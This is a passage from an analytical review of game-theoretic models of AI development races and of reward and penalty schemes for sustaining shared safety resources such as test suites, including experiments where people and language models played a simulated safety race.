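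### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each running a company. A safe move advanced the company one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each round, a player earned 1 if both moved safely and 2 if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds.

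The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of its moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers always kept their earnings from the rounds.

The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People were no safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, choosing the unsafe move about 56% of the time in both. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race either. In the 10% version, which the researchers added later, people chose the unsafe move 64% of the time.

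That version isn't a dilemma. Two players who are always safe can each expect 59, half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68, before allowing for the risk of losing everything.

| Cap on the risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

Players do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe only if the cap is above about 13%. The 64% therefore comes from a game in which unsafe play benefits both players, and the 56% from games in which it leaves them much worse off. A difference of eight percentage points is small for such a change in incentives.

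The prize helps explain why people took such risks. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, a player who makes a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival has a 10% chance of losing everything. That player has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. Fernández Domingos and Han accordingly find that always playing safe isn't an equilibrium under any of the three caps.

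Under the 90% cap, the only equilibrium among the simple strategies considered is to start safely and then copy the rival. This strategy succeeds partly because it loses to an always-unsafe rival, not only because it reciprocates. Against that rival, the player stays half a step behind, never faces the risk and collects 16.6, whereas matching the rival from the start would bring an expected 6.8.

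The exploratory results suggest that players responded to each other's moves. In one specification, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's opening move. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to make another. These results are associations, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

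This suggests that publicising rivals' restraint might do more than raising an already severe penalty. The suggestion is tentative because it comes from a short game between two volunteers in which a disaster hurt nobody else.

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the companies. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human figure at 54%, but a rival's last move, by far the best predictor of what people did next, predicted little about what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Claude Sonnet 5 made unsafe moves only 22% of the time, yet its choices tracked the rival's last move about as closely as people's did.

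These simulations can't replace evidence about companies. An instruction describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the larger models, so it's uncertain how well those models could follow the game.

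### Agreements that developers might keep

Some choices about safety are not a race for a single prize. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models whether people follow voluntary guidelines on AI. Each member of a group can comply, at a cost of c, or ignore the guideline. If too few members comply, there is a probability r that everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have. Otherwise, nobody suffers this loss. Members act on the risk and loss they perceive.

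Complying is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to decide whether the agreement holds. Suppose each member loses 0.5 on average if the agreement fails, and at least half the group must comply for it to hold. In a group of five, a developer decides the outcome if exactly two of the other four comply. If each is as likely to comply as not, the chance of this is 37.5%, so complying prevents an expected loss of about 0.19. In a group of 20, the chance falls to 17.6% and the prevented loss to 0.09. If complying itself lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, it is therefore worthwhile in the group of five but not in the group of 20.

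LaCroix and Mohseni simulate a population of 100 whose members copy those with higher payoffs. Compliance is more successful when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, and when members think failure would be likely and do serious harm. They recommend voluntary agreements among small groups, each starting with a few modest requirements. They also suggest that overstating the dangers may do less harm than understating them. Overstating them seems risky for a body that deals with the same five developers every quarter and needs them to believe its next warning.

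Five developers are a small group, which is encouraging, but the model has no rewards or penalties and assumes that anyone who agrees to comply does so. In the model, a developer that ignores the guideline saves only the cost of complying. If ignoring it also helped the developer advance in the race to build AI, the effective cost of complying could easily exceed 0.19.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, ask more generally what would make cooperation pay. They argue that a developer will cooperate more readily if it:

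- trusts the others to cooperate;
- gains more when everyone cooperates;
- loses less if it cooperates alone;
- gains less by exploiting the others;
- expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

In the race model with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 70%, a safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets 0.9 and 0.45. Safe work therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the developer is at least 82% sure that its rival will be safe. Guaranteeing 0.2 to a safe developer that loses to an unsafe one would lower that threshold to 71%. A penalty of 0.2 on unsafe work would lower it to 45%, because the penalty reduces the payoff from unsafe work whatever the rival does. At a disaster risk of 50%, an unsafe developer gets 1.5 against a safe rival, so without a penalty of more than 0.5, unsafe work has the higher expected payoff however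 sure the developer is that its rival will be safe.

Askell and colleagues also point out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on research and products. Their main precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. This supports combining cooperation among developers with outside enforcement, although nuclear operators weren't racing for a prize that only one could win.

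### When ordinary commons results apply

Results from ordinary commons games are a reasonable guide when sharing the resource has little effect on who wins the race. In the test-suite example, a free-rider gains 0.5 and loses 11 from the breakdown in cooperation, so contributing is still the better choice if free-riding adds less than 10.5 to the developer's expected prize. With a prize of 1,000, free-riding can raise the chance of winning by about one percentage point before cooperation breaks down. With a prize of 100,000, the limit is about one hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to measure. When the prize is that large, a designer should look for contributions that hardly affect a developer's speed.

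Contributing a test suite has little effect on the race if the people who write it would not otherwise be helping to train models. Giving up training time on a crowded cluster, however, slows a developer's own progress. Publishing a safety method may also affect the race if the method makes rivals' models more capable, particularly when some of them publish nothing in return.

How long a lead lasts also matters. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no final winner. If so, getting ahead would earn a developer a few quarters of extra profit, and one that broke an agreement to do it would still need the others' cooperation afterwards. Even then, the others would have to discover the breach before the lead became permanent.

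A scheme can also be designed to keep the shared resource from affecting the race. If all five developers must wait for the same tests before releasing a model, each loses time but none falls behind the others. However, a sixth developer outside the scheme would gain on the other five with every week of testing. Letting developers contribute money could help, since one that is short of skilled staff or computing time may be able to pay for test work without slowing its own models.

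## Setting rewards and penalties when the resource can run down

In the test-suite example, a fine of 0.6 stopped free-riding because the suite was worth the same every quarter. A fine is harder to choose when the developers' conduct changes the resource, because it then also changes how much they would gain by free-riding later.

This kind of feedback can lead to repeated shortages, as it does at Lake Lanier, Atlanta's main reservoir. When the water gets low, people hear calls to conserve it and some counties restrict its use, according to *Game theory shows how tragedies of the commons might be averted* (2016), a news release from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The restrictions and changes in rainfall end the shortage, people go back to using more water, and eventually there is another shortage.

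### How the model works

The model of Mandal and colleagues includes this kind of feedback. Each pair of players meets for many rounds, and in each round a player can give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner a benefit. In the paper's numerical example, the benefit is 2.2 when the shared resource is full and 2 when it is depleted. The resource level n ranges from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full), and payoffs at levels in between are weighted averages of the payoffs at 0 and 1.

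Each player uses a reactive strategy, meaning that it cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the previous round and with probability q if its partner free-rode.

| Strategy | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (sometimes forgives) | 1 | 0.2, for example |
| Always free-ride | 0 | 0 |
| Contrarian (exploits cooperators, helps free-riders) | 0 | 1 |

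The resource changes at the rate n(1 − n)(p + q − 1), so it grows when p + q is above 1 and shrinks when p + q is below 1. Two players with the same strategy cooperate in a fraction q/(1 − p + q) of their rounds, which is more than half if and only if p + q is above 1.

The institution steps in only when the two partners make different choices. It rewards the one that cooperated and penalises the one that free-rode. In the depleted state, the payoffs are:

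| | Partner cooperates | Partner free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | reward − 1 |
| Free-ride | 2 − penalty | 0 |

Separate rewards and penalties apply when the resource is full.

Strategies change slowly. Everyone uses the same strategy until one player tries a slightly different one. If the new strategy earns more, the whole population adopts it before anyone tries another.

### Reciprocity can save the resource on its own

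Without rewards or penalties, one extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the chance that its partner cooperates in the next round by p − q. In the depleted state, that higher chance is worth 2(p − q) to the player, so cooperating more raises the player's overall payoff when p − q is above 0.5.

A population that starts at p = 0.95 and q = 0.1 easily passes this test. Both probabilities rise until p is 1 and q is about 0.11, and the resource fills up. If the population starts at p = 0.5 and q = 0.3 instead, it fails the test, and both probabilities drop until q is 0 and p is about 0.42. Nobody then forgives a free-rider, cooperation dies out and the resource runs down completely.

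A population's starting point also limits where it can go. In these equations, its distance from tit-for-tat, √((1 − p)² + q²), stays constant as p and q change, unless one of them reaches 0 or 1.

Mandal and colleagues show that some strategies near tit-for-tat lead to a full resource whatever the rewards and penalties are. Incentives therefore matter most for populations that reciprocate weakly or not at all.

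### Protecting the resource from every starting strategy

A designer may not know how the players will treat each other at first. Mandal and colleagues find that the resource can't run down completely, whatever strategy the population starts with, if the incentives in the depleted state meet two conditions:

- reward + penalty > cost + benefit, which is 3 in the example;
- reward − penalty > cost − benefit, which is −1 in the example.

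The first condition is hardest to meet when two contrarians play each other. Once one cooperates and the other free-rides, they stay in those roles, because each responds to free-riding by cooperating and to cooperation by free-riding. Cooperation spreads only if the cooperator's payoff, reward − 1, exceeds the free-rider's, 2 − penalty.

The second condition deals with players that never forgive. Suppose q is 0 and everyone is free-riding. A player that cooperates once gets reward − 1. With probability p, its partner responds by cooperating in the next round, when the first player is free-riding again and gets 2 − penalty. Forgiving therefore pays if

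(reward − 1) + p × (2 − penalty) > 0.

This holds for every p only if the reward is above 1, which covers values of p near 0. The second condition covers values near 1.

| Reward | Penalty | Sum (must exceed 3) | Reward − penalty (must exceed −1) | Can the resource run down completely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | Yes, from some starts |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | −0.7 | No |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | −1.3 | Yes, from some starts |
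| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | −0.1 | No |
| 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | No |

Raising the penalty from 1.9 to 2.5 with the reward at 1.2 makes the scheme worse. A player that forgives gains 0.2 at first, but if its partner responds by cooperating, the player then incurs a penalty of 2.5 for taking a benefit of 2. When p is above 0.4, the player does better by never forgiving.

Penalties can protect the resource from every starting point only if the reward is above 1, while a reward above 3 can do so without any penalty. The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since Mandal and colleagues report that some schemes with a penalty larger than the reward fail it and still prevent complete tragedy from every starting point.

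### Why the resource may never settle

In the paper's main example, the penalty in the depleted state is 1.6, and the reward and penalty in the full state are both 0.5. A reward above 1.4 in the depleted state then meets both conditions. But the resource and the players' strategies can cycle endlessly if that reward is between 1.4 and 1.6, whereas they approach a steady state if it is above 1.6.

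The cycles arise because a player is penalised only when it free-rides on a cooperator. As cooperation spreads, free-riders meet more cooperators and are penalised more often, so cooperating becomes more attractive. The reward has the opposite effect, because a cooperator receives it only when its partner free-rides, which happens less often as cooperation spreads. Swings in behaviour therefore reinforce themselves and overshoot if the penalty is larger than the reward, and die down if the reward is larger. The tipping point is exactly 1.6 because the two incentives in the full state are equal.

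Mandal and colleagues illustrate the cycles with a reward of 1.5 and two starting strategies close to contrarian (p = 0.19, q = 0.81 and p = 0.15, q = 0.80). With the same incentives, a population that starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 fills the resource and keeps it full. The equations rule out cycles for any population that starts within about 0.5 of tit-for-tat. Developers that track who contributed and respond in kind would probably start inside that range.

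### A resource can survive and still be badly depleted

Incentives that prevent complete tragedy can still leave the resource partly depleted. For example, if players cooperate half the time whatever their partners do, they meet cooperators and free-riders equally often. Cooperating is then the better choice if the average of the reward and the penalty is more than its cost of 1. When the depleted-state reward is 1.7, this average is 1.65 in the depleted state and 0.5 in the full state. The average equals 1 when n is 0.57, and the resource settles there.

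| Depleted-state reward and penalty | Full-state reward and penalty | Where the resource settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 57% full |
| 2.0 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% full |
| 3.1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 35% full |

This helps to explain why Mandal and colleagues conclude that rewards alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation, although their own results show that a high enough reward stops the resource from running down completely, whatever the penalty. A scheme with a reward of 3.1 and no penalty keeps some of the resource but could leave it about two-thirds empty. The conclusion would be wrong if it meant that rewards can't prevent complete depletion.

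In each of these schemes, incentives become too weak as the resource recovers. Spending more on incentives in the depleted state does little to fix this, and raising the reward to 2 brought only a small gain. Strengthening the penalty in the full state may be more useful. In the researchers' simulations of a range of schemes, the resource always ended up full when that penalty equalled the cost of cooperating. At that level, a player gains nothing by free-riding on a cooperator.

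The model suggests that a cluster operator should keep charging for overuse even after the queue has cleared, because relaxing the rules lets the queue build up again.

### What changes when players don't remember each other

This model takes its feedback from *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016). In that paper, players meet once and don't respond to a partner's past conduct. Each player always cooperates or always free-rides, and the strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common. Free-riding has the higher payoff when the resource is full, and Weitz and colleagues examine the conditions needed in the depleted state for the resource to recover.

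They find that to avoid complete tragedy, someone who cooperates while others free-ride must do better than the free-riders when the resource has run down. If cooperating is better only when others cooperate too, even a population of cooperators ends in complete tragedy. The cooperators restore the resource, but free-riding then becomes more rewarding and spreads. Once the resource has run down again, nobody gains by being the first to cooperate.

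The reward in the depleted state must exceed the cost of cooperating. Mandal and colleagues' model requires the same condition to protect the resource from every starting point. A large penalty for free-riding on a cooperator, with no reward, creates the trap that Weitz and colleagues describe. Every population falls into it in their model, but some populations near tit-for-tat escape it in the repeated game.

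The incentives can be smaller, though, if players have no memory. If cooperators restore the resource as fast as free-riders degrade it, the reward and penalty need to add up to more than 2 in the example, compared with 3 in the repeated game. The difference comes from contrarians, which can't exist when players don't react to each other. A designer willing to assume that developers won't help free-riders and exploit cooperators could therefore set a total below 3.

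Weitz and colleagues also found cycles, and one of their examples shows how a reward can stop them. These are the gains from making the better choice in each state:

| | Against a free-rider | Against a cooperator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resource: gain from free-riding | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Depleted resource: gain from cooperating | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

When the first ratio is larger than the second, the system cycles, and the resource spends longer and longer near full and near empty. An extra reward of more than 0.5 for cooperating with a free-rider when the resource is depleted would raise the second ratio above 0.50. With a reward of 0.6, the resource would settle at about 76% full. A penalty for free-riding on a cooperator would lower the second ratio and make cycles more likely, which is consistent with the repeated game.

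Weitz and colleagues say the tragedy is averted when the resource settles at an intermediate level, but Mandal and colleagues call the same outcome a "component" tragedy. A scheme said to avert the tragedy of the commons could therefore leave the resource more than half empty.

### When everyone obeys and the resource still runs out

In both of those models, cooperators always replenish the resource. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) drops this assumption. Everyone in its model draws on a stock that regrows at a limited speed. The rules allow each user a share in proportion to the current stock, and violators take more. Inspectors catch violators with some probability and fine them.

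In their main example, 1,000 users share a stock with a capacity of 1,000. Each may take 0.5 per period when the stock is full and proportionally less when it isn't, and violators take 50% more than they are allowed. The expected fine is the chance of being caught times the size of the fine. Chen and Szolnoki's equations give these long-run results:

| Regrowth rate | Expected fine | Users who comply | Stock remaining |
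|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | All | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | All | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | All | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | None | 25% |

In the first row, everyone follows the rules and the stock still disappears, because the rules let people take more than can grow back. A higher fine wouldn't help, but cutting the allowance from 0.5 to 0.15 would leave the stock half full if everyone complied. In the last row, everyone breaks the rules, but a quarter of the stock survives because it regrows quickly.

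The fine matters most at intermediate regrowth rates. Full compliance requires an expected fine of about 0.04 when the regrowth rate is 0.6 and 0.125 when it is 1.0, because a violator's extra share is worth more when the stock is larger. Weak enforcement can also produce cycles, which *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* reports in a related model with a one-in-ten chance of detection and a fine of 0.1.

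For developers, this means setting the permitted amount of use before the fine. Suppose each of five developers may see 10% of a secret test set every quarter, and a question is useless once a developer has seen it. If the developers see different questions, half the set is used up in the first quarter even if they all obey the limit. Someone would have to replace half the questions every quarter to keep the set at its original size.

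### Penalties that rise with overuse

The models so far give each player two choices, but a developer can overuse a shared resource slightly or heavily. Kareva, Morin and Karev (2018), in *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers*, let users consume at any rate u up to a maximum. A user with u = 1 restores as much as it takes, and a user with a higher u takes more than it restores. Types of user that take more multiply faster, but an institution rewards users with u below 1 and penalizes those with u above 1.

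A slightly greedier type can spread if taking more raises its growth by more than it raises its penalty. In the main simulations, each extra unit of consumption adds 1 to growth, so the penalty has to rise by more than 1 per unit to prevent this.

Kareva and colleagues first tried a penalty of a(u − 1)/(u + 1), which can never exceed a. With a = 4, this penalty rises fast enough to discourage extra consumption only until consumption, u, reaches 1.83. Beyond that, a user already taking too much does better by taking more. They also tried a(u − 1)³, which rises faster and faster as overuse grows. It does little about mild overuse but stops the heaviest users from spreading. They conclude that penalties need to grow more than proportionally with overuse.

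Their estimate of how much enforcement this saves is less convincing. They report that the steep schedule works when a is about 0.2, compared with about 2 for the capped one, and describe this as a nearly tenfold reduction in the level of enforcement. But the two values of a multiply different formulas. At the maximum consumption of 2.5, the penalty is 0.68 under the steep schedule and 0.86 under the capped one. In the paper's equations, the steep schedule also prevents collapse but allows severe depletion, because it favours users with u = 2.3 and leaves the resource at about 0.16. The capped schedule favours users that take nothing and leaves the resource at about 1.67.

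Kareva and colleagues also conclude that rewards alone can't be expected to prevent the tragedy, which seems to conflict with Mandal and colleagues' result. But every schedule Kareva's group tested combined a reward for low consumption with a penalty for high consumption. In their equations, a reward of more than 2.5 for taking nothing would keep out even the greediest user, because that user gains only 2.5 from consuming. If consumption had no limit, no fixed reward would be enough.

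The two papers therefore differ mainly in how much a free-rider can take. In Mandal and colleagues' model, a free-rider can take one benefit per round, and a large enough reward can outweigh that benefit. A cluster account with a hard cap on its hours also limits what a free-rider can take. Web scraping has no obvious upper limit, so a penalty that rises with the amount taken makes more sense there.

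The right severity also depends on the mix of users. Kareva and colleagues found that a scheme that worked when heavy users were rare could fail when they were common at the start. Mild penalties did worse partly because heavy users multiplied before the penalties had much effect. An operator that expects several developers to be heavy users should therefore not plan to start with mild penalties and tighten them later.

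### What the model says about harsh penalties

Mandal and colleagues predict that moderate sanctions will work better than severe ones because severe punishment can make partners withdraw. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from their model because players in it can't leave. In *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma*, Shuvo and Kabir (2024) let players abstain in a related model and found that abstention can spread alongside cooperation. Harsh penalties can also make players lose too much by forgiving, and this objection does follow from Mandal and colleagues' equations.

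The paper also predicts that cooperation will be most stable when the resource regrows quickly. In the model, though, changing how fast the resource responds to the players' conduct does not qualitatively change the outcome. Chen and Szolnoki's results support this prediction better.

### How well the model fits AI developers

The model best fits two developers that repeatedly test each other's AI systems, because each can respond directly to what the other did last time. It fits a test suite shared by five developers less well, because a developer that stops contributing punishes all four others, including any that contributed.

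An institution could approximate the pairwise incentives in a group of five by scaling each member's reward or penalty to what the other four did. With a reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 1.6, a lone free-rider would pay the full 1.6, and each contributor would receive one-fourth of the 1.5. The payments would stop when everyone contributed. The institution would have to know who contributed each quarter, and the model assumes that it always knows this without error.

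The players in the model are also identical. If developers differ, a single rate high enough to deter the developer that gains most from free-riding could make the penalty so large that the others stop forgiving each other.

The race to build AI could undermine the most encouraging result. An extra act of cooperation returns at most 2 in the depleted state. If contributing also slowed a developer's work on its own models, and the developer lost more than 2 by contributing, no amount of reciprocity would make it worthwhile.

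Companies can also change strategy much faster than the model allows. In the model, cycles develop as slightly different strategies take over a large population one after another. Five developers might rewrite their policies overnight after a change of leadership, so the cycles can't be used to predict how many quarters a boom or a shortage would last. The model is more useful for finding incentives that weaken at the wrong moment, which an operator can check for without knowing how fast developers adapt.

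The institution costs nothing in the model. *The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies* (2024) instead studies schemes that involve taxes. Cost matters especially for the cycles, because the institution collects 1.6 from each pair of one cooperator and one free-rider and pays out the reward. In the example, the steady state therefore requires the institution to pay out more than it collects while the resource is depleted.

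Depletion in the model is also mild. Cooperating gives a partner 2.2 when the resource is full and still gives 2 when it is gone, whereas a fully leaked test set is worth almost nothing as a secret test. The model's resource can also recover from any level above zero, so a cycle that takes it down to 1% does no permanent damage. Leaked questions can't be made secret again, so a scheme for a test set has to prevent the first collapse.

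## Choosing between reward and punishment and working out the cost

In the test-suite example, a reward or a penalty of just over 0.5 a quarter is enough to stop free-riding, but the two differ in cost. If the amount is rounded to 0.5, rewarding all five developers for contributing costs 2.5 a quarter, which is a third of the 7.5 that the suite is worth to them after their own costs. The payments also have to continue for as long as developers contribute only because of them. A penalty costs nothing to impose when everyone contributes, although the institution still has to pay for checks.

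Penalties cost most when few developers contribute. Most models of institutional incentives assume that an institution spends money to impose a penalty, for instance on investigators and lawyers. If it spends 0.5 on every penalty of 0.5, its quarterly bill is:

| Contributors | Rewarding every contributor | Penalising every free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
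| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Rewards are cheaper with up to two contributors, and penalties are cheaper with three or more. An institution that always picked the cheaper option would never spend more than 1 a quarter.

### Paying for detection

If the institution catches only one free-rider in five, a penalty of 0.5 costs a free-rider just 0.1 on average. The penalty has to be 2.5 to have the same effect as before. Fewer checks save money but require larger penalties. Suppose that checking one developer's tests costs 0.4 and always reveals free-riding:

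| Share of developers checked each quarter | Penalty needed | Cost of checks per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.2 |

A developer can refuse to pay a penalty and leave, which limits how far large penalties can replace frequent checks. If leaving means losing access to the suite, a developer with a discount factor of 0.88 gives up future benefits worth 11, so it won't pay a penalty larger than that. The institution therefore has to catch at least one free-rider in 22. If the suite is open to everyone, a developer loses nothing by leaving, and the institution can't enforce even a small penalty without legal powers.

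Checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the institution checks 20% of developers each quarter and wrongly fails one in ten of the contributors it checks. The penalty then has to rise to about 2.8, because contributors sometimes receive it too. With all five developers contributing, the institution would penalise an innocent one about once every ten quarters, and each mistaken penalty would cancel out nearly two quarters of that developer's benefit from the suite.

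Rewards need checks too. If the institution pays everyone it hasn't caught, a free-rider with a four-in-five chance of escaping detection usually collects the reward as well. The reward then has to be 2.5, and paying it to five contributors costs 12.5 a quarter, which is more than the suite is worth. Paying only developers whose contribution has been confirmed by a check is much cheaper. An institution that checks one developer in five and gives 2.5 to each contributor it checks spends an average of 2.5 a quarter, plus the cost of the checks.

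### Rewarding first and penalising later

Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, studied an institution with a fixed budget. It either divides the budget equally among contributors as a reward or spends it equally on penalising free-riders. A lone contributor therefore gets a large reward, and a lone free-rider gets a large penalty. With a budget of 1.6 and each unit spent changing a payoff by 1, the five developers would face these incentives:

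| How many of the other four contribute | Reward for contributing | Penalty for free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

Rewards alone would get contributions started, but only three developers would contribute because a fourth would receive just 0.4 for joining. If the institution used only penalties, it could keep all five contributing but couldn't get them started, since each developer would risk a penalty of only 0.32 when everyone free-rides. If it pays rewards until three developers contribute and then switches to penalties, the incentive stays above 0.5 at every stage. Either incentive alone would need a budget of more than 2.5 to do the same.

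Chen and colleagues' own example uses groups of five drawn at random from a large population and a multiplier of 2. To guarantee full cooperation from any starting point, rewards alone or penalties alone need a budget of 0.6 per member, while their equations give about 0.31 for the switching policy. It is best to switch when half the population cooperates, or earlier if a unit spent on penalties has more effect than a unit spent on rewards. This threshold doesn't depend on the budget or the multiplier.

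Chen and colleagues also report that restoring full cooperation after one player defects costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties. This ratio grows with the size of the population, so it doesn't apply to five developers. In the first table above, rewards cost four times as much as penalties when one free-rider is left.

Five developers would see the switch from rewards to penalties coming, but they would have little reason to delay it to keep the rewards. With a budget of 1.6 and two contributors, each contributor gets 0.8 a quarter and each free-rider gets 1, whereas everyone gets 1.5 once all five contribute. Starting with rewards also suits a resource that can run down, which needs rewards to recover and then penalties to stay full. According to the review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, both incentives raise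 cooperation, but experiments are less clear about which works better.

### Finding the cheapest scheme for a target

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) shows how an institution can calculate the incentive it needs to reach a target, such as cooperation at least 90% of the time, at the lowest cost. In the model, N players change strategy one at a time and, as in the race model, tend to copy those who earn more. β measures how strongly payoffs affect this choice. At β = 1, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who earns 1 more. Very occasionally, a player switches to the other strategy at random.

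In the long run, nearly everyone is cooperating or nearly everyone is free-riding most of the time. For cooperation to prevail for at least a share ω of the time, the incentive has to be at least

gap + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β),

where the gap is how much more a free-rider earns than a cooperator without incentives. For the five developers, the gap is 1 and not 0.5, because what counts in this model is a free-rider's lead over a contributor.

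| Target share of time cooperating | Incentive needed at β = 1 | Incentive needed at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 2.15 | 1.23 |

Duong and Han calculate the total cost by multiplying the time the population is likely to spend at each number of cooperators by the cost at that number, then adding up the results. They prove that rewards cost less than penalties when the incentive is smaller than the gap, and more when it is larger. An incentive smaller than the gap produces cooperation less than half the time, so penalties are cheaper when the target is cooperation more than half the time.

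The smallest incentive that reaches the target isn't always the cheapest. In one example with three players and a β of 10, raising the reward from 1.94 to about 2.16 lowers the total cost from 26.4 to 25.6 because the population settles sooner.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, let the institution choose at each step between rewarding every cooperator and penalising every free-rider, whichever is cheaper. They prove that this never costs more than using either incentive alone. For five developers with β = 1 and a 90% target, their equations give a total cost of 80 for rewards alone, 72 for penalties alone and 42 for the mixed scheme. Mixing stops saving money if one incentive has at least four times as much effect per unit spent as the other.

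These totals cover only the period when some players cooperate and others free-ride, so they leave out the main cost of rewards. If everyone ends up cooperating, rewarding the five developers would cost another 7.7 at every later step, while penalties would cost nothing. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024) analyses a scheme that limits this cost by paying rewards only while the number of cooperators is below a set level. But if payments stop once all five developers contribute, either penalties or the threat of losing each other's cooperation has to keep them contributing.

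The calculations also assume that the institution always knows how many players are cooperating. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025), which extends the method to other games, makes the same assumption. For the test suite, the institution would have to check every developer's work every quarter, at a cost of 2.0 in the example above, which could easily cancel out the saving from the mixed scheme.

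### When more cooperation means less welfare

An institution can also spend more on cooperation than the cooperation is worth. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulated 50 players who meet once in pairs. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Rewards and penalties with the same effect on payoffs produced the same amount of cooperation but affected welfare differently.

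In one case, each unit the institution spent on rewards added only 0.7 to cooperators' payoffs. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, when around half the players cooperated. In another, each unit spent on penalties took 3 from free-riders, and welfare was highest with a penalty of about 1.6, when around 80% cooperated. Larger incentives produced more cooperation in both cases, but the extra cooperation wasn't worth the cost. But if a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the institution, welfare keeps rising as the reward gets larger.

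Rewards kept welfare above zero over a much wider range of sizes and efficiencies than penalties, which did so only when each unit spent took more than 2 units from free-riders. Han, Duong and Perc found a similar conflict with peer incentives, where punishment usually led to more cooperation than reward but lower welfare.

### Whether a penalty destroys value

These welfare results depend partly on how the models calculate total welfare. A reward that costs the institution 0.5 and gives a developer 0.5 leaves the total unchanged. For a penalty, the models subtract both the free-rider's loss and the institution's spending. That is reasonable for a suspension that leaves machines idle, but a fine transfers money to the institution, which can spend it on something useful.

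For the test suite, an incentive of 0.5 gives these totals per quarter. The middle column shows the total if each penalty also costs the institution 0.5, and the last column shows the total if collecting a fine costs nothing.

| Contributors | Welfare with rewards | Welfare with penalties that destroy value | Welfare with fines counted as transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
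| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The method of counting makes no difference when everyone contributes. It matters in the simulations because players keep trying free-riding at random and the institution keeps penalising them. Five developers that understood the rules might rarely incur a penalty.

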